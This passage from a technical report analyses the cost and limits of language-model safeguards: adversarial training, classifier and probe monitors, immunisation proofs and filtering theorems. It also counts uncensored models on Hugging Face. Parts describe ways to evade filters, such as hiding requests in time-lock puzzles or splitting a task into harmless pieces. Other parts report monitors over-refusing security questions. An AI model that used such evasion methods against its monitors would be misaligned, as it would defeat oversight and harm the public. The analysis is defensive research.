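|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.00 | 35.0 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 35.5 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54.3 GB |
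| TAR | 2.50 | 70.6 GB |
| PATCHER, stages in turn | 2.25 | 44.1 GB |
| PATCHER, stages in parallel | 1.55 | 91.0 GB |

PATCHER would be impractical if it did not reuse its attack vectors. A fresh attack for every defence update would take as many steps as 300 ordinary training runs, or about 300 hours at the same speed.

The parallel version saves time but probably not computation. If each stage uses one chip, 1.55 hours amount to 3.1 chip-hours, compared with 2.25 for the sequential version. The parallel version suits developers who have spare chips and need to finish sooner.

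The 2.50 hours measured for TAR is less time than its developers needed. The timed run used 250 outer steps and small batches, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 outer steps to build their knowledge models. At the same speed, 750 steps would take 7.5 hours.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already found a way to avoid most of the attack steps. They wanted to train against attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps, which would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps if they ran each attack separately. Instead, they ran only the 64-step attack and used its intermediate weights as the results of the shorter ones. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, they still had to move some of the training state off the chips during each simulated attack. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory when they tried to repeat TAR on a model of that size.

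Latent adversarial training seems to need much less compute. R2D2 took 128 chip-hours for a model with 7 billion weights, and the latent method of Sheshadri and colleagues needed about 36 times fewer. If R2D2 took about the same number of chip-hours in both studies, the latent method took three to four.

These figures are all for a single training run, but developers usually need several runs to find good settings. The PATCHER paper tested 16 combinations of settings for Booster and eight values for Vaccine. If every Booster trial was a full run, the search took about 53 hours, compared with 3.32 hours for one run.

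### Larger models and new versions

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion weights, while the strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Tamirisa and colleagues say that scaling TAR up is computationally challenging.

A rough extrapolation suggests that a large developer could supply the computation PATCHER needs. If the 2.25 hours were on one chip, and time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 500 billion weights would need about 750 chip-hours. The extra memory PATCHER uses over ordinary training would grow from 9 GB on the small model to about 3 terabytes, the capacity of 38 chips with 80 GB each. The actual requirements would be higher, because a large developer would use bigger batches and more data, and the chips would spend time exchanging results. Even a hundred times as much computation would be small compared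 with what it takes to train such a model. A greater risk for the developer is paying for the run and finding that the defence does not work at that size.

Adversarial training produces one particular set of weights, so the developer has to repeat it for every new base model. PATCHER states that Vaccine, Booster and TAR need careful retuning for each model size, and describes its own method as easier to transfer. A provider can keep the same guard model when the main model changes, but a probe needs at least a new threshold.

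### Computation for each answer

Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double a provider's computing costs, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Smaller classifiers need less computation. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added 23.7% to the computation in tests by Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the 2026 system adds about 1%.

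Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs that Anthropic tried along the way, taking the older pair of classifiers as 100:

| System | Added computation | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

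If the older pair adds 23.7% to the main model's computation, the final system adds 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure.

The saving follows from a simple formula. Let c₁ be the cost of the first check, which every exchange goes through, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that reach the second. The average cost is:

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, C is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic makes c₁ almost zero, so C falls to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous value.

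In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, the main model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe has one learned weight for each activation, 188,416 in total, and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Google's results are similar. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model used as a monitor, and that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a cascade performed nearly as well as the best language-model monitor with a fraction of the computation. The paper suggests using the savings for a stronger second check or human review.

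Probes have one-off training costs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best result. Training one design on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. Their window probe avoids this expense because it is trained only on short prompts.

These comparisons leave out the ongoing computation and time that updates require. Swanda and colleagues typically run a test version of their monitor continuously alongside the live one, which duplicates part of the work. They take days or weeks to release a new classifier in stages.

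### Delay and memory

Users notice delay rather than computation, and the amount of computation alone doesn't determine the delay. A classifier that runs on other chips while the main model writes adds computation but little delay, whereas one that must approve the prompt before the first word appears adds its full reading time to the wait. Converting Anthropic's percentages into seconds therefore requires knowing its hardware and how it schedules the checks.

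A cascade also spreads delay unevenly. Suppose the second check takes half a second and the answer has to wait for it. If 5.5% of exchanges reach that check, it adds an average delay of under 0.03 seconds, but users in those exchanges wait the full half second. A customer whose ordinary questions look suspicious would wait more often than others.

For someone who runs a small model at home, the main drawback of a guard model is the memory it needs. A main model with 4 billion weights takes 8 GB at two bytes per weight, and a guard of the same size takes another 8 GB, so a graphics card with 12 GB can't hold both. Quantising both to half a byte per weight reduces the total to 4 GB, though the user should then recheck the guard's errors. The probe in the example above would take less than 0.4 megabytes, so it would suit a home computer well, but someone has to train it for the particular main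 model.

### Refusals on live traffic

Anthropic's figures for refusals are harder to compare than its figures for computation. In the later comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic and the final system refused 0.05%, a reduction of about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even less. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first generation, a nearly eightfold difference, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said at the time that this increase was not statistically significant.

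The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. This is better evidence than a sample of 5,000 conversations, which would contain only two or three refusals at that rate. The new classifiers ran in the background during that month, so the figure does not measure how users react to being refused.

Refusals also depend on how much the monitor covers. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, because they had prioritised resistance to attack over convenience. An improved version covering the same chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics refused about 1.74%. Anthropic's headline figure of 0.38% was for a version that covered only chemical weapons. A provider that adds fraud, hacking and self-harm to the list should therefore expect a refusal rate above 0.38%.

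### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a service receives 10 million prompts a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then raises 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-positive rate, then:

$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%$$

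A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The table below adds two versions, and all rates for them are assumed. In one, the second check examines only the 10,095 flags and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 2% of the false alarms. In the other, the provider makes the first monitor more sensitive, so it catches 99% of harmful prompts but flags 5% of harmless ones. The second check then confirms 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

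| Arrangement | Prompts given a second check | Harmful prompts caught | Final false alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check on its flags | 10,095 | 85 or 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Looser first monitor, then a second check | 500,000 | 94 | 500 | 16% |

Running the second check only on the prompts the first monitor originally flagged takes little compute, but it misses about ten more harmful prompts because the second check also makes mistakes. Loosening the first monitor so that it flags more prompts recovers most of them but requires 50 times as many second checks. Anthropic's system also uses a looser first check, and the compute required is manageable because that check is a probe.

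The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check confirmed half of the 10,000 false alarms, perhaps because both monitors had learned from the same data, fewer than 2% of the remaining flags would be correct. Even with better monitors, most flags would be wrong when harm is this rare. At Anthropic's live rate of 0.05%, a service of this size would refuse 5,000 prompts a day, and if only 100 of the day's prompts were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

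### Reviewers and private prompts

Human review is expensive unless a second automated check filters the flags first. If a reviewer takes two minutes per flag and costs $40 an hour, the service in the example needs about 336 hours of review a day with one monitor. This costs about $13,500 a day, or $142 for each harmful prompt found. Adding the second check reduces review to under ten hours a day and the daily cost to about $380.

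Reviewers also label the examples used to train and test monitors. Swanda and colleagues explain that the error rate in labels for harmless data must be lower than the monitor's target false-positive rate. If the target is 0.1%, a reviewer who mislabels one harmless prompt in 200 has an error rate five times the target. They therefore combine several sources of labels and send people mainly the uncertain or important cases.

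Testing against human attackers costs money too. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in a trial with an estimated 183 active participants and about 4,720 hours of attacks. This works out to only about $20 an hour because they paid mainly for successful attacks. Hiring experts by the hour would probably cost more. A provider has to repeat at least part of this testing when it redesigns the monitor.

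Human review reduces users' privacy. In the example with one monitor, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless prompts a day, or 3.65 million a year. Some could contain a patient's symptoms, a client's legal problem or a company's unpatched security flaw. A second automated check would reduce the number of harmless prompts read to about 73,000 a year, as long as reviewers saw only the prompts still flagged after that check.

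A provider that limits the data it keeps has less evidence for improving its monitor. Swanda and colleagues store prompts only with the customer's permission, and they remove or reduce personal information where applicable. When they can't use real prompts, they test new versions of the monitor on artificial or previously collected prompts. These may not resemble the requests of a hospital or law firm that has opted out of logging, so the customers with the most sensitive data may also get the least reliable monitoring. None of these studies quantified the loss of privacy.

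### The cost of refused work

A defence with a low average refusal rate can still refuse specialists often. Kramár and colleagues tested 16 monitors on harmless security questions and found false-positive rates from 4.7% to 25.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three language models tested, had the highest rate. The probe with the lowest rate still flagged 7.8% of very long ordinary prompts.

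Longer conversations also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations about security, and the window probe flagged 11.5%. These rates are consistent with 12 and 7 false alarms in a set of 61 artificial conversations, so the difference between the two monitors may be due to chance. Both rates are far above those for ordinary coding prompts, which were under 1%.

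The window probe's false-alarm rate on security questions is partly a deliberate choice. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave a false alarm on a security question one twenty-fifth the weight of a false alarm on ordinary traffic, because they consider occasional errors of this kind acceptable. This choice puts the burden on security firms. If a firm's staff ask 1,000 harmless questions a day and the provider blocks everything the window probe flags, they lose 67 answers. Assuming it takes five minutes to reword each question or find the answer elsewhere, the firm loses more than five hours of work a day. A provider with many such customers could choose different weights for them.

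There is much less evidence for medicine and law. Google's study covers only hacking, and Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither study measures refusals for a doctor who asks about overdoses or a lawyer who describes a client's crime. Toxicologists and researchers who study pathogens probably face more refusals than the average user, since the Anthropic probe raised more false alarms on scientific requests.

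Adversarial training can also cause unnecessary refusals, as it did with R2D2 and one version of WARDEN. The developer of an open-weight model can't correct these refusals in copies that people have already downloaded.

| Defence or cost | Who pays | Size of the cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Developer, for each base model | Perhaps 3 to 4 chip-hours for 7 billion weights | Weak: inferred from a comparison with R2D2 |
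| TAR | Developer, for each base model; users, through lost ability | 2.5 times the duration of ordinary refusal training in a short run | Moderate for lost ability, which outsiders confirmed; weak for time |
| PATCHER | Developer, for each base model | 2.25 times the duration of ordinary refusal training, or 1.55 times with extra chips | Weak: its developers' own timing, probably on one very small model |
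| Separate classifiers or guard models | Provider, host or local user, on every exchange | 23.7% more computation in Anthropic's first system; up to double with a guard as large as the main model | Moderate: the company's own measurement |
| Probe with a second check | Provider or host, on every exchange | About 1% more computation | Fairly strong for Anthropic's models, with a month of live traffic; untested on customised models |
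| Human review | Provider or host | About $380 to $13,500 a day in the example | None: assumed rates and wages |
| Wrongly refused work | Customers and their users | At most 0.05% of general traffic in Anthropic's final system; 4.7% to 25.5% of harmless security questions in Google's tests | Fairly strong for general traffic; weak for security; almost none for medicine and law |
| Loss of privacy | Users | About 73,000 to 3.65 million harmless prompts read a year in the example | None: no measurement |

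## Mathematical results on what training and filtering can guarantee

An experiment can show that a defence held against the attacks tried, while a proof can also cover untried attacks, but only if its assumptions are true of the real system. Proofs about changes to the weights mostly concern how many training steps an attacker needs, and those about filters mostly show that no filter of a given kind can catch everything.

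### Conditions for an immunised model

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, defined what a defence must achieve before a model counts as immunised against harmful fine-tuning. Let f(θ_t) measure how harmful the model is after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and let φ be the highest level the defender accepts. They set four conditions:

- Resistance: in the strong form, f(θ_t) ≤ φ for every t, so no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful. In the weak form, crossing φ only has to take more steps than the attacker can afford.
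- Stability: before any attack, the immunised model does harmless tasks about as well as the original and is no easier to jailbreak.
- Generalisation: the defender does not have the attacker's data, so resistance must extend to harmful examples that played no part in building the defence. A harder version requires it to extend to other kinds of harm.
- Trainability: harmless fine-tuning improves the immunised model about as much as the original, in a similar number of steps.

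Trainability is optional, because a model that nobody can train still resists attacks. But Rosati and colleagues expect that without it, ordinary users would push to undo the defence for harmless reasons.

These definitions do not show that an immunised model can exist, but they help to classify failures. TAR fell short on stability, and PATCHER failed to generalise to one unfamiliar dataset, where it lost most of its advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generalisation more broadly in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They tested four immunisation methods, changing the attacker's data, training method or starting weights one at a time. Most of the tests used image models. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

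Some recent work aims only for weak resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes its method, BECON, as slowing such fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and reports a clear trade-off between resistance and overall performance.

The four conditions cover only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, by an attacker who can't afford to train a model from scratch. They leave out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. A model could also meet all four and still fail against someone who does no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than training takes.

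### Distance, speed and the number of steps

A model with one weight shows how the number of steps depends on where the attacker starts. Suppose that the weight is d units from a harmful setting, that each training step closes 10% of the remaining distance, and that the model turns unsafe once 1 unit remains. After n steps the distance is d × 0.9ⁿ, so the attacker needs

$$n=\frac{\ln d}{-\ln 0.9}\quad\text{steps, rounded up.}$$

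If each step closes 10% of the remaining distance, an attacker who starts 2 units away needs 7 steps, and one who starts 10 units away needs 22. Starting five times as far away therefore takes only about three times as many steps, and each further fivefold increase adds only about 15. Slowing the attacker down works better. If each step closes only 1% of the remaining distance, the same two attacks take 69 and 230 steps. This is an illustration, not a model of real networks, which have billions of weights and many harmful settings.

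Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also prefer slowing an attacker's fine-tuning to increasing the distance the weights must move, for reasons that do apply to real networks. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and methods designed to increase that distance have not worked. A defender could instead try to make the training get stuck, but the points where this happens are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can move the weights away from them.

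The speed of training depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Take a harmful loss with two weights, a and b, and its minimum at zero:

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac12 K b^2$$

With learning rate η, each step multiplies a by (1 − η) and b by (1 − Kη). If η is larger than 2/K, b overshoots zero by more each time and training diverges. An attacker who uses the safe rate η = 1/K shrinks a by 10% per step when K is 10, but by only 1% when K is 100. Sharp curvature in one direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows training in the others.

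For a bowl-shaped loss with maximum curvature K, the best general method that uses only slopes is certain to come within ε of the minimum after this many steps:

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2K\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}\;-\;1$$

θ₀ is the starting weights and θ_* the weights at the minimum. Quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles k. But k is a number of steps that always suffices, and a particular attack may finish sooner. A defender who raises k takes away the attacker's assurance of quick success, which is weaker than proving that success will be slow. Real losses are also not bowl-shaped everywhere, and the corresponding formula for other losses guarantees only that training reaches a flat spot, which need not be a harmful model.

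### Locking a model by reshaping its weights

SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), the method that Rosati and colleagues built on this theory, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. Each layer of a network stretches its input more in some directions than in others. SpecDef multiplies the strongest stretches in a few layers by a large number α, then adds a layer to each that cancels the change. In a one-weight model y = 2x, this amounts to writing

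$$y=u\,v\,x,\qquad v=2\alpha,\quad u=1/\alpha$$

With α = 10,000, u is 0.0001 and the output is still 2x. But adding just 0.0001 to u now doubles the output, so the attacker has to take tiny steps. If α is large enough, any step small enough to be stable is too small to have an effect at the precision computers use to store numbers.

The team tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which another method had removed biological knowledge. With α = 10,000, every attempt to retrain the knowledge broke down, after 10 to 13 steps on average. General test scores changed by no more than about a point, even with much larger multipliers. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because steeper slopes speed up training as long as it remains stable. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, runs without the defence took an average of 293 steps to reach the attacker's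 target. Runs with α = 1,000 reached the target or broke down after an average of 33 steps, and their average final score was above the target.

The same experiments included an independent test of pretraining filtering. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored above 60% on the biological questions after about 126 steps, though its developers' results had suggested this would take thousands.

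SpecDef blocks harmless training along with harmful training, so it fails the trainability condition completely. For example, a law firm could not train a locked model to write in the firm's drafting style. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an early version as a lock on all further training and compared it to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music that the law forbids people to circumvent.

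This kind of lock may need legal backing because a skilled attacker can open it. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who understands the method can restore normal training by enlarging the model, and that the extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier α. On a small model, a multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the locked model about 4 times larger, and a multiplier of 10 million forced them to make it about 10 times larger. With the larger multiplier, the average time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

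A further theorem extends this weakness to other methods. If inputs have a limited size and the operations between the tables of weights don't amplify them much, any method that can raise the curvature without limit must do so through the tables of weights, where the attacker can undo it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling training speed can prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money, but can't secure a model against a well-resourced attacker.

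The theorem does not rule out every defence built into the weights. If a developer filtered some knowledge out of the training data, restoring normal training speed will not give the model that knowledge. But neither this work nor PATCHER's propositions, which bound the error in a training gradient, establish a minimum number of steps that every attacker must take.

Strong resistance to modification might require other protections, such as encryption or hardware that runs only authorised weights. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* notes that someone could still use a model they cannot modify to train a new one that they can, which is called distillation. The paper proposes a way to make such copies perform worse.

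### Judging text by its meaning

Some filters enforce rules about form, such as a ban on a list of slurs, which a computer can check by comparing text. Most monitors enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can completely enforce rules about meaning.

Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument concerns computer programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any method that correctly classifies every program by what it does. For example, a program might run a long calculation and do something harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and no general method can do that. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as they acknowledge. A filter could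 still block every program it can't show to be safe, but it would block many harmless programs too.

Another part applies to text of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter reads only the answer and does not have the code. A permitted sentence about the weather could then stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that has to block every text that might carry a forbidden meaning must block everything or nothing.

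That requirement is extreme, since a practical filter blocks text that is probably harmful rather than all text that could conceivably be harmful. The proof also does not cover activation probes or monitors that read the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that either could provide a guarantee.

Filtering is easier when the forbidden strings are known. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for secret values the model was supposed to withhold. No secret got through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. An encoded secret could in principle still pass, so this is strong experimental evidence rather than a guarantee. For most harmful content, nobody can write a complete list of forbidden strings.

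Glukhov and colleagues also show that a harmful task may consist of parts that are harmless on their own. A user can request the parts in separate conversations and combine them, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time will find nothing harmful to block. But the user has to know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, a user could assemble any text from single letters supplied by a model, but only if they already knew the text. The danger therefore depends on how much expertise the assembly takes, which varies by task.

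The same lead researcher later looked for a guarantee that is still possible. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers helps someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question:

$$\text{leak}=p_{\text{after}}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The leak depends on p, the probability that the person assigns to the correct answer, before and after using the model. A rise from 25% to 50% is a leak of 0.35, and a rise from 25% to 90% is 1.15. A provider can guarantee a limit on the expected leak if it also limits the number of questions. It can do this by returning empty answers at random, more often when the possible leak is larger. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such guarantee makes the model less useful, because honest users need much of the same information.

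The guarantee depends heavily on limiting how many questions a user can ask. Suppose leaks simply add up and the provider tolerates a total of 1. If a user can ask 100 questions, each answer may leak 0.01. If the user can open ten such accounts, each answer may leak only 0.001. With unlimited questions, the allowance per answer falls to zero.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to derive a different limit. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message so that opening it takes a set amount of time, even for someone with many computers. In one design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the large number's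 factors. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can, but this has not been proven.

The main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts, has no access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model. For any varied source of ordinary prompts, there is some model for which harmful prompts can be written that the filter cannot distinguish from the ordinary ones. In outline, the attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. This gap in computing time is realistic because providers want monitors that add only a small percentage to their costs.

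The model in the proof is much less realistic, because Ball and colleagues construct it specifically to find and open such puzzles. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. Such cases justify taking the theorem seriously, but they don't show that ordinary language models have the weakness. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is stronger than the theorem supports, since a proof that some models defeat every fast prompt filter doesn't show that every filter in use has a hole.

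They also prove versions in which the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. These results hold even for filters that run longer than the model, as long as the filters cannot break the encryption. A provider has little reason to fear that its own model was built to help an attacker, but a host that downloads an altered model from a stranger has more reason, since the stranger could have built in such a key. However, the proof shows only that such a model can exist, not whether anyone could make one by fine-tuning an ordinary model.

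The theorem for answers is more abstract. For every model there is another whose answers are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in a more general framework. The proof constructs both the second model and the measure of harm, and neither that model nor the filter can compute the measure while the model runs. The theorem therefore has little bearing on harm a reader would recognise, such as bomb instructions. It is more relevant to Ball and colleagues' example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

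They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe without access to its internals. This does not establish that such access would be enough. An activation probe avoids the gap in computing time because it reads activations that the model produced with its full running time. If the model solved a puzzle, those activations might contain some trace of the puzzle's contents, but only experiments could show whether a probe would recognise it.

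### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

These results cover only the worst case, meaning the best possible attack or a specially constructed model. A defence that fails in that case may still make real attacks too slow or expensive for most people. Glukhov and colleagues accept much of this in their 2023 paper. They note that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, and they recommend its usual tools, such as access controls and user monitoring.

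The reply is convincing for a monitored service. Suppose that each attempt by an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (p) and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the account closed (c). The chance that an account succeeds before it closes is:

$$\frac{p}{p+c}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.01}\approx 1\%$$

The attacker would need about 70 accounts for an even chance of one success, and identity checks make each new account harder to get. If the provider never closed accounts, the attacker would have the same chance with about 7,000 attempts from a single account.

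This protection depends on noticing the attempts. If someone splits a harmful task into harmless requests, or hides the request as in the theorem by Ball and colleagues, c is close to zero. The provider then has to rely on checking the whole account.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer count their attempts to break a defence or close their account. The attacker can retry in private and then publish the altered model for anyone to download. If breaking a defence costs $50,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is $5 each. A defence that costs twice as much to break raises that to $10. Casper and colleagues hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous, but it has to be too onerous for the most capable person willing to share the result, not just for the average user. A lock on all training makes that harder to achieve, because many honest users would also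 want an unlocked copy and have a reason to publish one.

Making safeguards harder to remove can still help with open-weight models in some cases. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data is not trying to remove them, so a modest increase in difficulty may be enough to prevent accidental damage. The difficulty may also stop an attacker with an unusual aim, if few people share that aim and none of them has published a suitable model. For common kinds of misuse, this protection lasts only until someone releases a copy without the safeguards and others find it.

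## Observation of community-modified models in circulation

People have published thousands of models without safeguards, mostly on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing model weights. Anyone can see which models are on the site and roughly how often people download them, but not how people use them. Estimates of harm, and of how much of this use a monitor covers, therefore depend on indirect evidence.

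### Counting models that no longer refuse

The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company looked for unguarded models, which are open-weight models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 repositories for January 2024 to early March 2026, each holding the files of one published model or dataset.

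GPT-5 then sorted the repositories and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original unguarded models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. No person checked a sample of these decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search also favours models openly described as unguarded. If a company's harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's refusals, the model's description is unlikely to contain any of the search terms.

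People published about 89 originals a month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool that automates the removal became available in November. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. At that share, other methods still produced about 155 a month, more than the earlier total, so the tool probably explains most of the increase but not all. The split is uncertain because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of the method used.

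About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers. Most of the experiments on adversarial training used models of about this size, so the tested models at least resemble the ones people modify most often.

Chinese base models accounted for 1% of new entries in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference for Chinese models. If only Western developers adopted tamper-resistant training, it would miss about half of new entries, and producers could easily switch to other base models.

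WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that over 6,000 models on Hugging Face had lost their refusals through one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story from the same month, reports a claim by the automated tool's author that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded these 13 million times. The figures from 10a Labs imply that only about 800 originals had been made with the tool by early March, but his total covers a later date and may include compressed copies.

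| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Original unguarded models | 10a Labs, data to early March 2026 |
| 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 10a Labs, data to early March 2026 |
| Over 6,000 | Models modified by one method | WXXI News, May 2026 |
| Over 3,500 | Models made with one tool, according to its author | The Irish Times, May 2026 |

These numbers can't be added together or placed on one growth curve, because the same model may appear in several of them.

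### How copying keeps a model available

The original version of a modified model often needs more memory than a home computer has, so other people compress it and publish the smaller copy under their own accounts. 10a Labs calls these people redistributors and found at least 1,011 of them, compared with at least 1,055 producers of original versions. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Production is spread widely, with 61% of producers publishing a single model, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

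The operators of these three accounts seem to have different motives. The largest account takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with users, so it largely follows demand. Another selects models whose names or descriptions suggest that they do not refuse. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and includes unguarded ones incidentally. 10a Labs inferred these motives from what the accounts publish and how they describe themselves.

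Some participants have a commercial motive. One online service commissioned an unguarded model from a well-known hobbyist producer and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Redistributors then made 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model, as they do with hobbyists' own models.

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals may have no copies, while popular ones have dozens.

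Copies make a model hard to withdraw. Suppose that a platform finds and removes each repository with probability r, independently of the others. A model with k copies then remains available with probability:

$$P=1-r^{\,k+1}$$

If the platform finds and removes each repository independently with a probability of 80%, a model with an original and two copies has a 49% chance of keeping at least one repository online. With nine copies, the chance is 89%. In practice, removals would not be independent, because a copy often names its source and the platform could follow these links. But the platform cannot remove copies in other registries or on private computers.

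10a Labs points out that the few large redistributors are the bottleneck in this supply. Acting against them would affect more models than acting against the same number of producers. It would also affect ordinary users, since some of these accounts mostly convert models that still have their safeguards. The effect might not last, because much of their work is automated and someone else could take it over.

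One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs states that further copies of these persist elsewhere, but does not report how many it checked. The evidence of re-uploading is better for image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the models came from Civitai, another sharing platform, which had banned them under pressure from payment companies. Civitai had given uploaders advance notice, and users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

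### Downloads, labels and actual use

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Hugging Face, had access to the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The platform then held more than two million models, so the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found would be about 0.6% of that number.

Modified models in general are far more common than unguarded ones. In a study by Longpre and colleagues, trained annotators traced the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which together account for about half of all downloads. Weighted by downloads, 21% were made by fine-tuning an earlier model, 16% by continuing its initial training and 4% by quantising it. At least 7% had gone through two or more rounds of changes.

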